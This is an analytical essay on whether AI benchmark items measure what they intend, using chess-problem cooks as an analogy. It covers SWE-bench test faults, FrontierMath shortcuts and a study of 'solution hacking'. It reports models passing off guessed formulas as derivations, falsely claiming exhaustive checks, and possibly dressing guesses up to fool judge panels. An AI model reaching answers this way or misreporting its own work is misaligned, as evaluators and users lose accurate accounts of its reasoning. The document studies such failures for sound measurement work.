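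Suppose the best move is worth ten pawns and the second-best is worth two. Their winning chances are 0.95 and 0.35, so the puzzle passes with a gap of 0.60. But a two-pawn advantage is often enough to win. If it is enough here, the second-best move also wins, and the puzzle has passed despite having what a study composer would call a cook.

The test can also reject a puzzle that has only one winning move. If that move is worth two and a half pawns and every other move leaves the position equal, the gap is only 0.43. The position from the 1998 championship would almost certainly fail for this reason. Feng and colleagues report that some puzzles from chess books were not unique when they analysed them with Stockfish, and it would be interesting to know how many of those had a real second solution.

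The formula allows puzzles in which the solver is losing. For example, a best move worth minus one pawn and a second-best worth minus five are 0.54 apart. Selkee and colleagues exclude such puzzles in a stricter version of the test, which they use when they also check whether a puzzle matches the requested theme.

The comparison follows only the engine's main line, so it can miss a second solution after any other defence. Under the codex, such a second solution would normally count as a blemish in a direct mate. The problem is more serious if the engine picks the wrong defence as the main one, because the line that contains the point of the puzzle may then go unchecked.

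A model trained against an engine may also learn to produce positions that the engine handles badly. Feng and colleagues saw this with their difficulty measure, which depended mostly on how deep Stockfish had to search to find the solution. Some generated positions let the defender give a series of meaningless checks, which made them harder for engines but no more interesting. Feng and colleagues don't report the same problem with uniqueness, but an engine computes that score too.

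People still reviewed the best puzzles before publication. Jonathan Levitt, one of three experts whose comments appear in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* by Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025), thought the endgame positions were not yet good enough to win prizes but could be in future. Matthew Sadler, another of the three, liked a puzzle with a promotion to a knight, but regretted that Black could reach a position where White "still has to work hard for the win".

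Lichess had filtered its puzzles for uniqueness before either group used them. When Feng and colleagues applied their version of the test to a million of the puzzles, 95.25% passed, and Selkee and colleagues got 95.05%. About one in twenty therefore passed Lichess's uniqueness test but failed another of the same kind. By contrast, any two correct programs that search every line of a mate in two will agree about the key.

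## When a second route makes a benchmark item faulty

A cook makes any chess problem unsound, but a second route to a benchmark item's answer may be harmless. The item is meant to measure an ability, and a model can often show the same ability in several ways.

For example, an invented item could ask how many ways there are to choose three chairs from a row of ten so that no two are next to each other. The reference answer is 56, and the grader checks only the number. The item's author wants to test whether a model can derive the count from a general argument, without listing the cases. Any current model can solve this item, but it works as an example because readers can check it by hand.

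In the author's own argument, we remove the three chosen chairs and line up the other seven. This leaves eight gaps, counting the two ends, and each gap can hold at most one chosen chair. The answer is therefore the number of ways to pick three of the eight gaps, which is (8 × 7 × 6) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 56.

### Routes that pass and routes that use the ability

A benchmark item is sound for measurement if every route open to the model that ends in a response the grader passes uses the tested ability. If even one of these routes doesn't use the ability, a pass no longer proves that the model used it.

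M can be larger than P even when the item has no fault. For example, a model may use the ability to find the gap argument but then multiply wrongly, and the grader should reject its answer.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) state much the same condition in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*: a score supports a claim about a capability only if that capability remains necessary for success. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set the stricter condition that a task should be solvable "if and only if" the agent has the target capability, which also rules out tasks that a capable agent cannot pass.

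Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, calls these two failures construct-irrelevant easiness and construct-irrelevant difficulty. For example, a sight-reading test is too easy for a musician who already knows the piece. A test of subject knowledge is too difficult if pupils who know the subject but read poorly can't follow its wording.

A chess composer wants P not only to lie inside M but also to have exactly one member, the author's solution. The chairs item could have a dozen derivations and still be sound for measurement.

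However, a single accepted solution doesn't guarantee that P lies inside M. Taverner's two-mover has only one key, but guessing is also a route to it.

P also depends on the model and its tools, whereas the legal moves in a chess problem are the same for every solver. A model that can run code can instantly list every choice of three chairs from ten. If the item asked for 300 chairs out of 1,000, no model could list the choices, so that route would not be in P. An unchanged item can therefore become unsound when a new model can do something that older ones could not.

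Shao and colleagues point out that an available shortcut does not invalidate a run in which the agent never used it, so an unsound item can still produce a genuine pass. They add that a model can spoil a measurement without breaking any rule, for instance by searching the web for an answer it was supposed to work out. They measure the damage as the score obtained through the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it.

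### Second answers, valid alternatives and invalid shortcuts

People often describe an item as having "another solution" when they could mean any of three things.

They may mean a second correct answer. Suppose the chairs item did not make clear whether the order of choosing matters. If order matters, the answer is 336, because each set of three chairs can be chosen in six orders. A grader that accepts only 56 would then fail a reasonable response. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which re-examined a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, has a category for questions with multiple correct answers, such as those where one option is a synonym of the recorded answer. This fault makes a model lose marks it deserves, and gives it no new way to pass.

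A valid alternative is a different route to the same answer that still uses the tested ability. For the chairs, a model could start with all 120 ways to choose three chairs from ten and subtract those that include neighbouring chairs. There are nine pairs of neighbouring chairs, and each can go with any of the eight other chairs, which makes 72. But this counts each of the eight runs of three neighbouring chairs twice, so the model should subtract only 64, which leaves 56. The author may not have thought of this argument, but it tests the ability to derive a count as well as the argument with the gaps does.

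A model can also reach 56 by an invalid shortcut that doesn't require the tested ability. It could count the choices for rows of five, six, seven and eight chairs and get 1, 4, 10 and 20. These numbers go up by 3, 6 and 10, so it might guess that the next increases are 15 and 21, which gives 35 for nine chairs and 56 for ten. The guess is right, but the model has no justification for extending the pattern.

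The grader receives the answer 56 in all of these cases except the one with a second correct answer. But a solver who finds a cook in a two-mover writes a visibly different key on the answer sheet.

### From deriving to finding

Complete enumeration is harder to classify than the pattern guess. A model that lists all 120 choices and counts the good ones proves that the answer is 56, at least as reliably as the gap argument does. But the author wanted a general argument, so listing is an invalid shortcut for this item.

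If the author had only wanted to test whether a model could work out the right number, listing would be a valid alternative. Guessing from the pattern would be valid too if the author accepted a well-supported conjecture.

| Route to 56 | Tested ability: derive the count | Tested ability: find the count |
|---|---|---|
| The gap formula, with its argument | Intended route | Intended route |
| Subtracting the bad choices | Valid alternative | Valid alternative |
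| Listing all 120 choices | Invalid shortcut | Valid alternative |
| Continuing 1, 4, 10, 20 | Invalid shortcut | Valid alternative, if a conjecture is enough |

Both columns have the same prompt, grader and model responses. With these four routes in P, the item is a sound test of finding but not of deriving. It can fail even as a test of finding, because a model that remembers the number 56 from its training has not worked anything out.

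To exclude pattern guesses, an author can look for a problem in which the obvious pattern breaks. One example asks for the maximum number of regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of points marked on it. For one to five points, the answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, but for six points the answer is 31. A model that keeps doubling will answer 32 and fail, so that particular guess is not in P.

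In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) found similar guesses in early-2025 models' solutions to olympiad problems. They label these guesses "proof by example" and "solution by trial-and-error". In one of their examples, the task is to find all functions for which f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). The model tries simple forms, finds that f(x) = kx works, and stops. Its answer is correct, but it skips most of the difficulty, which is showing that no other function works.

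Some developers test finding an answer and deriving it separately. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built one benchmark of 400 olympiad problems with short answers and another of 60 that require a full proof, partly because guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it. In 2025 the model Grok 4 scored 73.1% on the short answers and 18.6% on the harder half of the proofs. The two benchmarks contain different problems, so the difference between these scores does not measure how often Grok 4 guessed.

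Luong and colleagues also rewrote short-answer problems to make guessing harder. One had asked for a formula in terms of a number *n*, and they set *n* to 25 to hide the pattern. The new version has 50 sets of *m* numbers each. Every number belongs to exactly two sets, no two sets share more than one number, and the task is to find the largest possible *m*. The answer is 49. Each number in a set is shared with a different one of the other 49 sets, so a set can have at most 49 numbers. A full derivation must also show that 49 is possible. But a model could guess 49 from the number of other sets, so the change probably makes guessing less likely without preventing it.

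All of this assumes that the author has said what the item tests. In Messick's example, skill at communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of "mathematical power", which includes both knowledge and communication. Of the benchmark papers Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested. When the definition is contested, the boundary of M is too, so two careful people can disagree about whether an item is sound without either making a mistake.

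### How the chess faults match

Each of the four faults in the chess codex has a rough counterpart in benchmark items.

| Chess fault | Closest item fault | In the chairs item |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | Unsolvable task | The author recorded 65 by mistake, so correct work fails |
| Cook | Unintended route | The model continues the pattern 1, 4, 10, 20 |
| Short solution | Skipped steps | The model recalls a ready-made formula and puts in 10 and 3 |
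| Dual | Interchangeable steps | The model counts the bad choices before or after the total |

Nobody can solve a chess problem that has no solution, but a model can pass a benchmark item with faulty tests if its answer has the same fault. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 coding items published on the forum LessWrong, describes an item involving an operator called "is not one of". The number 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, so the operator should return true, but the item's tests expect false because the benchmark copied them from a version of the software in which the operator was faulty. A correct program fails these tests, while a program with the old fault can pass.

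Benchmark authors also set impossible tasks on purpose. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. An item with no solution can be sound, but only if its grader distinguishes a reasoned refusal from an empty response.

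Cooks and unintended routes are only loosely alike. A cook is always a fault in a chess problem, even if it is more beautiful than the composer's solution, but an unintended route harms a benchmark item only if it lies outside M.

A chess problem's stipulation gives the number of moves White needs, so the codex can define a short solution as one that takes fewer. Few benchmark items specify a number of steps, so the author can only compare a model's route with their own. A model that takes fewer steps may have skipped the ability being tested, for example by recalling the formula for the chairs, or it may have more of that ability than the author expected.

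The analogy between chess problems and benchmark items is weakest for duals. A helpmate is usually unsound if two of its moves can be played in either order, whereas the order of two independent steps in a calculation doesn't matter unless the grader compares the model's work line by line with the author's.

### When the grader rejects correct work

An item that no response can pass meets the definition of soundness, because P is empty and the empty set is a subset of every set, but the item measures nothing. A useful item also needs a grader that passes correct work, including work that looks different from the reference.

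Sometimes a correct answer differs from the reference answer only in notation. Luong and colleagues give the example of a model answering "all real numbers except −4" when the reference answer writes the same set as two intervals. To handle such cases, they used a language model as the grader and compared its decisions with those of human experts. It rejected 8 of 525 correct answers and accepted 1 of 275 wrong ones.

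A software repair can differ from the reference in far more ways. The best-known evidence concerns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs in which the model never sees the tests that grade its repair. Secondary accounts disagree on whether the benchmark's flawed tests reject correct repairs or accept wrong ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, the February 2026 announcement that it was giving up the benchmark, reports that they reject correct ones.

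OpenAI audited 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked any problem they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the items, or 82 of the 138.

- In 35.5% of the audited items (49), the tests were too narrow. They required details of one particular implementation and so rejected repairs that worked.
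- In 18.8% (26), the tests were too wide. They checked for functions that the task description never mentioned.
- The other 5.1% (7) had miscellaneous faults.

One of the narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The task was to make pylint use type hints when drawing diagrams. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, although the task description does not mention it. A model that writes a working fix but gives its function a different name fails with an import error.

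OpenAI's example of a wide test comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The task description covers only one fault, a function that misses one root of an equation. The developers had fixed this together with two other faults, and the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed because they had not fixed the other two.

The figure of 59.4% applies only to items that were hard for o3. OpenAI also says in its summary that all of the faulty items have tests that reject correct work, but its detailed account includes faults in the descriptions and the seven miscellaneous cases. Narrow and wide tests account for 75 items. Even if the other 425 items were perfect, 15% of the benchmark would be faulty, well above the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had previously estimated in *SWE-bench Verified*.

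The same benchmark also accepts wrong repairs, which may be why accounts of the audit differ. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines passing repairs by three coding tools. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in the original fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing repairs failed. They also generated new tests to compare the repairs with the developers' fixes, and 29.6% behaved differently. They checked 77 of these by hand and judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong. Altogether, they estimate that the faults raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

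In one example, SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates whenever a certain setting was off. One tool's repair skipped the check when the setting was off. The false error disappeared and the tests passed, but the program now accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

OpenAI's audit looked only at items that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find many cases like this. If an item's tests accept a wrong repair, o3 would tend to pass the item, which would keep it out of the sample. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither gives the full error rate.

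The two faults can also occur in the same item. In one item from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not clearly ask for. A model working only from the description would probably fail. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning shows it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. This was one of 31 items that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. When a test rejects most repairs based on the description alone, models that pass are more likely to have remembered the original repair.

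Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, attribute many such errors to solution fixation, in which benchmark authors get attached to their own implementation and assume that its choices are obvious. The instructions for one ScienceAgentBench item specify a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but the grader checks for drug names such as "Foscarnet". Human reviewers missed this in several rounds of review. A chess composer can likewise know the key too well to look for another, but can at least test a mate problem with a program that hasn't been given the intended solution.

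Marking the working as well as the answer doesn't remove the problem. Luong and colleagues gave their automatic proof grader a reference solution and marking guidelines, and its average scores agreed closely with those of human experts. But on individual proofs, the grader sometimes missed logical errors and sometimes marked down correct solutions because they were unconventional.

OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. The audit found some tests that rejected correct repairs and others that checked too little and let incomplete repairs pass. Human reviewers chose insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the review led by AI agents put the figure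 at 4.1%. Adding tests would catch more incomplete repairs, but each new test could also require something that the task description doesn't specify.

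## Unintended routes in mathematics and science benchmarks

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of several hundred hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them unpublished. The easiest need advanced undergraduate mathematics, and the hardest, in Tier 4, can take experts weeks to solve. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may run Python code while it works, and it earns the point if its final answer is correct, whatever route it took. The answer is often an integer or an exact expression. Epoch AI sometimes asks the mathematician who wrote a problem to comment on a model's solution, and some of these solutions took routes the author had not planned.

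### Numerical shortcuts and a 2011 preprint

Jay Pantone works in analytic combinatorics, which uses calculus to count things. Models solved two of his problems, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that he judged the solutions valid but said they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. The problems are private, so outsiders can't see what the shortcuts were. One common numerical shortcut is to compute a quantity to many decimal places and then look for an exact expression that matches.

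If Pantone wanted to test whether a model could derive an exact result from theory, a model that finds the result by computation has avoided the test. The developers of HorizonMath, a benchmark that includes unsolved problems about exact formulas, exclude a similar route. They compare a proposed formula with a very precise numerical value. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, HorizonMath's developers also use a language model to reject entries that rely on numerical root-finding.

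FrontierMath has no such filter, and it lets models use Python. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* lists "the execution of involved computations" among the abilities that FrontierMath tests. Pantone also accepted the solutions as valid. On this evidence, they are valid alternatives, because the models did all the work themselves with tools the benchmark provides. They would be invalid shortcuts if the two problems specifically tested theoretical derivation.

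The other case is harder to classify. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. According to a preliminary analysis in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the model appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about it. The model broke no rule, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on an earlier round of tests, expressly permits searching the web and looking up papers.

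Mathematicians search the literature too, and it takes some understanding to see that an obscure paper helps and to apply it. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) explains that the benchmark has no pure look-up problems, but that some require the solver to adapt obscure knowledge. Epoch AI also argues that background knowledge can partly replace creativity, because someone who knows more of the earlier work has less to reinvent. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to recombining known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. The preprint case seems to fall between the two.

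But the problem's author had never heard of the preprint, so can't have meant to test whether a model could adapt it. A pass in Tier 4 should show that a model can do work that takes experts a long time, and here somebody else had done much of that work in 2011. If the preliminary analysis is right, using the preprint was an invalid shortcut, even though it was permitted. Pantone's problems are different because the models still had to produce the whole result.

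Problem authors can hardly rule out this kind of shortcut by checking the literature themselves. One FrontierMath contributor believed that a formula his problem relied on had never appeared anywhere, until a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

Models also often take the intended route. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved a Tier 4 problem by Jonathan Novak, who said that its approach was identical to the one he had in mind. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, reports a more systematic check on 112 of its problems. The reviewers confirmed that the correct model solutions used the same core ideas as the contributors' own. They saw no case of a model succeeding with reasoning that the author had not known, although an author can know about a shortcut without intending anyone to use it.

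### Guess-proof answers

FrontierMath protects against shortcuts mainly through a rule that answers should be guess-proof, meaning a solver is very unlikely to get them right without doing the work. Most answers are large integers or complicated exact numbers, so random guessing scores about 0%.

Contributors gave the rule different weight. Daniel Litt has written that he did not fully internalise it. Another contributor treated it as a critical constraint and thinks the problems vary greatly in how guessable they are.

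Questions with unguessable answers can be hard to write. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions, aiming for answers that were "unguessable". Roughly, this meant that a reader given several guesses would have no realistic chance of finding the answer without working out any details. This was "sometimes hard to achieve" because several questions had very few possible answers. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar problem in physics, where elegant results often come out as 0, 1/2 or π, however the physicist derives them.

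A large or complicated answer protects only against blind guesses, which models seldom make. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) had models state a final answer with no working and collected the top 64 candidates for each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the dataset. The candidates were spread over wide ranges that differed from problem to problem, which suggests that the guesses drew on relevant knowledge. A benchmark accepts only one answer, so these models could not have scored 73% by guessing. But a model that has narrowed the possibilities to a few dozen needs much less reasoning to pick the right one.

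Requiring a large answer doesn't stop a model from guessing a formula and calculating the answer from it. Epoch AI saw Deep Think do this on a variant of one of FrontierMath's public sample problems, which concerns a procedure called the stack-sorting map. Solving the problem requires either knowing a formula that Defant published in 2020 or deriving it again. In some runs, Deep Think recalled the formula but credited the wrong paper. When it tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by calculating the quantity for small cases and extrapolating. Epoch AI says that the real problems are harder than this sample and that their design makes the strategy harder to use, but adds that models can be "quite adept" at it.

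Another way to make an item guess-proof is to choose a problem whose plausible answer is wrong, such as counting the regions formed by chords between points on a circle, where the count stops doubling at six points. One FrontierMath author thinks models fail his problem because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. When he met the problem in his own research, he had to attempt a proof and found that the truth was more subtle.

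Models can also reach answers by running code. Stump and colleagues had a rule that a question's difficulty should not come only from computation. In early tests with code execution switched on, models used brute force, ran out of time and generally did worse, so the organisers switched it off. In September 2026 they switched it back on, along with web search, for a newer set of models, and GPT-6 Astra solved 91 of the 100 questions. The score counts correct final answers, so some of the 91 may have come from the kind of computation the rule was meant to exclude.

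### How often models take shortcuts

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, tried to measure how often models reach correct answers by invalid shortcuts, which they call solution hacking. Under their definition, the answer is correct, but at an essential step the model substitutes a shortcut for the ability that the item targets. The shortcut must lie outside the set of methods that experts accept for the task, which is much the same as the set M in the previous section. They apply the definition through three questions:

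1. Does the shortcut replace a step that the item is intended to test? Guessing an incidental value doesn't count.
2. Does it bypass the ability, or is it another legitimate way of using it?
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer independently, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

Two of their chemistry examples are similar but fall on opposite sides of this boundary. In the legitimate one, a model had to identify a metal salt. It derived an equation linking the masses of the metal and the rest of the compound, then tried iron, checked all the conditions and used the equation to rule out the alternatives. In the other, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, checked that the percentage matched and stopped. The answer was right, since thallium carbonate is 87% metal and thallium nitrate 77%, but the model never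 calculated either figure.

To get a standard for comparison, Ren and colleagues had 21 PhD-level experts label 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each solution was labelled by one expert, who later reviewed the label. The same three models then served as a panel of judges. The panel receives the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and flags a solution by majority vote. No model judges its own work, so when one of the three wrote the solution, the other two must agree to flag it.

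The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to items from Humanity's Last Exam. These figures include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition covers only those with correct answers. The panel flagged 60.4% of GPT-4.1's solutions to the competition and exam items, but only about 7% of those flagged had the correct answer.

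Part of the rise with difficulty also comes from the choice of models. The figures for the harder sets pool eleven models, including GPT-4.1, which was deliberately included as a weak model, while those for the easy set come only from strong models. With only the strongest current version from each family, the rate still rises substantially, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%.

For benchmark scores, the more useful figure is the share of correct answers that the panel flagged. It ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. Subtracting the flagged answers from the score can change the order of the models, as these five of the eleven show:

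| Model | Correct answers | Correct and not flagged | Share of correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 21.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 44.1% |

GPT-5.5 drops from first place to third. But Gemini has an advantage because it is one of the judges. The panel flags a Gemini solution only if both of the other judges object, whereas two votes out of three are enough against GPT-5.5. Ren and colleagues recognise this asymmetry and use a single outside judge when comparing successive versions of the same model.

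The form of the answer may matter as much as the difficulty of the problem. The panel flagged only 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, compared with 42% on the mathematics items of Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that integers are easier to search for and check than symbolic formulas. If so, requiring answers that are hard to guess helps prevent shortcuts, though it can't exclude all of them.

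### The six consecutive primes

The main mathematical example in Ren and colleagues' paper is less convincing than the thallium salt. The problem gives a 32-digit number *N* and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is *N*. The model took the sixth root of *N*, about 200,162.3, then tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality and multiplied candidate sequences until one gave *N*. Ren and colleagues classify this as a hack under all three of their questions, partly because the model verified "only that the discovered candidate matches the given product".

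But matching the product is enough, because no other set of primes can multiply to *N*. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order. The model was also right to look near the sixth root of *N*, 200,162.3, because the smallest of the six primes must be below it and the largest above it. Only five runs of six consecutive primes meet this condition, and anyone can check them all.

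The search therefore establishes the answer, and the third question should have been decided in the model's favour. Ren and colleagues' table of legitimate methods includes testing candidates where this is an accepted method and the check is conclusive. They say the search replaced an "intended number-theoretic derivation" but don't describe that derivation, so it is hard to tell what the model avoided.

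As with listing all 120 choices of chairs, whether the search is valid depends on the ability being tested. It is a valid alternative if the item tests whether a model can find the primes, but an invalid shortcut if the item tests a particular derivation. In the second case, the flaw is in the item, because it allows such a short search. A chess composer would not object to a solver finding the key by trying every move, since a program proves the problem sound in the same way.

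This example doesn't undermine the whole count. Numerical search and enumeration account for 16.3% of the flagged mathematics solutions, and for less in physics and chemistry, so most of the flags would remain even if every search were legitimate. The largest group, at 44.0%, is guessed formulas. In one case, the task was to find the longest tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model claimed that a formula for the maximum was known, checked it for four, six and eight points, and applied it to 1,038 without any argument that longer tours were impossible.

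### Whether the rates are lower bounds

Ren and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts with the experts' on 293 solutions and found that the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged. They therefore describe all their rates as lower bounds.

| | Panel flagged it | Panel did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert found a shortcut (103) | 63 | 40 |
| Expert found none (190) | 32 | 158 |

The panel flagged 95 of these solutions and the experts flagged 103, so the panel under-counted shortcuts in this sample. It missed 39% of the real shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. At the same error rates, it would over-count in a sample where few solutions contain shortcuts, because its false flags would outnumber the shortcuts it missed.

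Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a general formula for the point where the two kinds of error cancel out. It is the false-flag rate divided by the sum of the false-flag rate and the miss rate. Here that is 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.388), or about 30%. If the panel's error rates were the same everywhere, it would over-count whenever the true rate was below 30%:

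| True rate of shortcuts | Rate the panel would report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8% |
| 10% | 21.3% |
| 20% | 25.7% |
| 30% | 30.1% |
| 40% | 34.6% |
| 50% | 39.0% |

Running the calculation backwards to correct the rates would raise the 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam to about 46% but lower the 28.3% for competition problems to about 26%. The 28.3% would therefore not be a lower bound.

The panel's error rates can't be the same on all problems. If it wrongly flagged 16.8% of clean solutions everywhere, it would report at least that rate even if no model took a shortcut, but it reported only 2.2% on the easy problems. Correcting that 2.2% with the same error rates gives minus 33%, which is impossible. Ren and colleagues correctly cite the 2.2% as evidence that the panel doesn't flag solutions indiscriminately. But it also means that the panel wrongly flags clean solutions more often on hard problems,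 which could account for some of the rise from 2.2% to 37.4%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that applying one set of measured error rates to several models means assuming the judge errs equally often on each. The experts labelled solutions by only three of the eleven models, so nobody has tested this assumption for the other eight.

There is also reason to think that 30% is too high. When choosing the 300 solutions, Ren and colleagues deliberately over-sampled those that an earlier, single-model auditor had flagged. The sample therefore has too many clean solutions that look suspicious and too many shortcuts that are easy to spot. If the panel tends to misjudge the same solutions as the auditor, its false-flag rate in an ordinary sample would be lower than 17% and its miss rate higher than 39%. Both changes would lower the point at which the panel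 starts to under-count.

An appendix to the paper corrects for this sampling. Experts confirmed 62.6% of the solutions that the first auditor had flagged and found shortcuts in 20.7% of those it had passed. Oversampling flagged solutions doesn't distort either figure, because each describes one group separately. When Ren and colleagues applied the corresponding figures to the full set for the three strongest models, the estimated rates rose from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. The figures printed in the paper for each subject give somewhat smaller increases, to about 33%, 21% and 33%.

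This is good evidence that the overall rates for these three models on hard problems are too low, at least by the standard of the experts' labels, but it doesn't extend to every number in the paper. The 8.2% of Gemini's correct answers is the most doubtful, since a false-flag rate of 8%, half the measured one, could produce nearly all of it. The real false-flag rate may be lower still for correct answers, because some false flags came from honest mistakes that the judges read as fabrication, and correct solutions presumably contain fewer of these. The paper gives no separate error rates for correct answers, so it is unclear how much of the 8.2% is real. The 44.1% for GPT-4.1 is based on very few correct answers, with roughly 15 of 34 flagged.

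The experts' labels are also uncertain, because only one expert labelled each solution and the experts marked some cases as borderline. The experts were most useful where a judgement required them to work something out. In one case, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, and the first auditor accepted this claim. The expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

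### Telling models not to take shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also tested prompts that forbid shortcuts. They wrote four versions and tried them with the three panel models on competition and Humanity's Last Exam items. All four let the model give up if it could not find a rigorous solution. The strictest also required the model to state its method before it started and afterwards mark each key step as derived or guessed.

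With the strictest prompt, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The models gave up on 22.5% of the items. The share of answers that were correct and not flagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the lost accuracy had never reflected the intended reasoning. They argue that the share of correct and unflagged answers should have risen if the models could have derived the answers they had been guessing.

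But 3.4 of the 8.2 points of lost accuracy came from answers that the panel would have accepted as clean, so the prompt also discouraged a fair amount of honest work. The effect varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.2 points of correct, unflagged answers under the strictest prompt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.6.

In a milder prompt, models were told that a correct value would get no credit unless it followed from the reasoning, but that exhaustive search was allowed where it was the intended method. Accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, and the share of correct and unflagged answers rose slightly, to 35.1%. On competition mathematics, another version of the prompt raised this share from 51.9% to 56.2%. Some models could evidently derive answers that they had previously reached by a shortcut. A pass reached by a shortcut is therefore no evidence that a model has the ability, but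 it doesn't show that the model lacks it.

The flagged share is also a slightly suspect measure, because Ren and colleagues built the prompts and the panel from the same expert labels. A model prompted with what the judges object to might present a guess as a derivation. The panel already had trouble with this, and many of the shortcuts that the first auditor missed were recalled answers or formulas surrounded by convincing text.

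### Requiring a proof

A more direct solution is to require a proof. Epoch AI gives an example from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the fewest attempts that guarantee a snail can cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns while avoiding hidden monsters. Deep Think gave the correct answer, 3, in four runs out of ten, but its reasoning was completely wrong each time. An olympiad marker would have rejected those four solutions, while a grader that checked only the number would have accepted them.

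Adamczewski and Bloom go further in FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A guess or a numerical match gets no credit, and there is no published solution to copy. However, a model can find a correct argument and still fail if it can't write the proof in Lean, sometimes because Lean's library lacks standard results that the argument needs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the four other systems solved none.

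A checked proof may not follow the route the problem's author intended. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof solved a hard olympiad problem in Lean by working through low-level cases, whereas a person would have looked for a more conceptual argument. Epoch AI called the solution "particularly uninspiring" but accepted that it was correct.

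## Items answerable from part of the question or in fewer steps

Ren and colleagues looked for shortcuts by judging each model's written solution, which requires experts or a panel of other models. A partial-input test takes less work. It hides something the item needs, such as the question itself, and has the model answer from what remains. If the hidden part is necessary, the model should do no better than chance.

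### What the score means

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items with four options each, so random guessing gets about 250 right. With the questions hidden and only the options visible, a model gets 410. The simplest explanation is that the options completely give away some items and reveal nothing about the rest. If *g* is the share they give away, then

*g* + 0.25(1 − *g*) = 0.41

and *g* is 0.16 / 0.75, or about 21%. The model gets all 213 of these items right and guesses about 197 of the other 787. The share is larger than the 16-point excess over chance because the model would have guessed a quarter of the 213 anyway.

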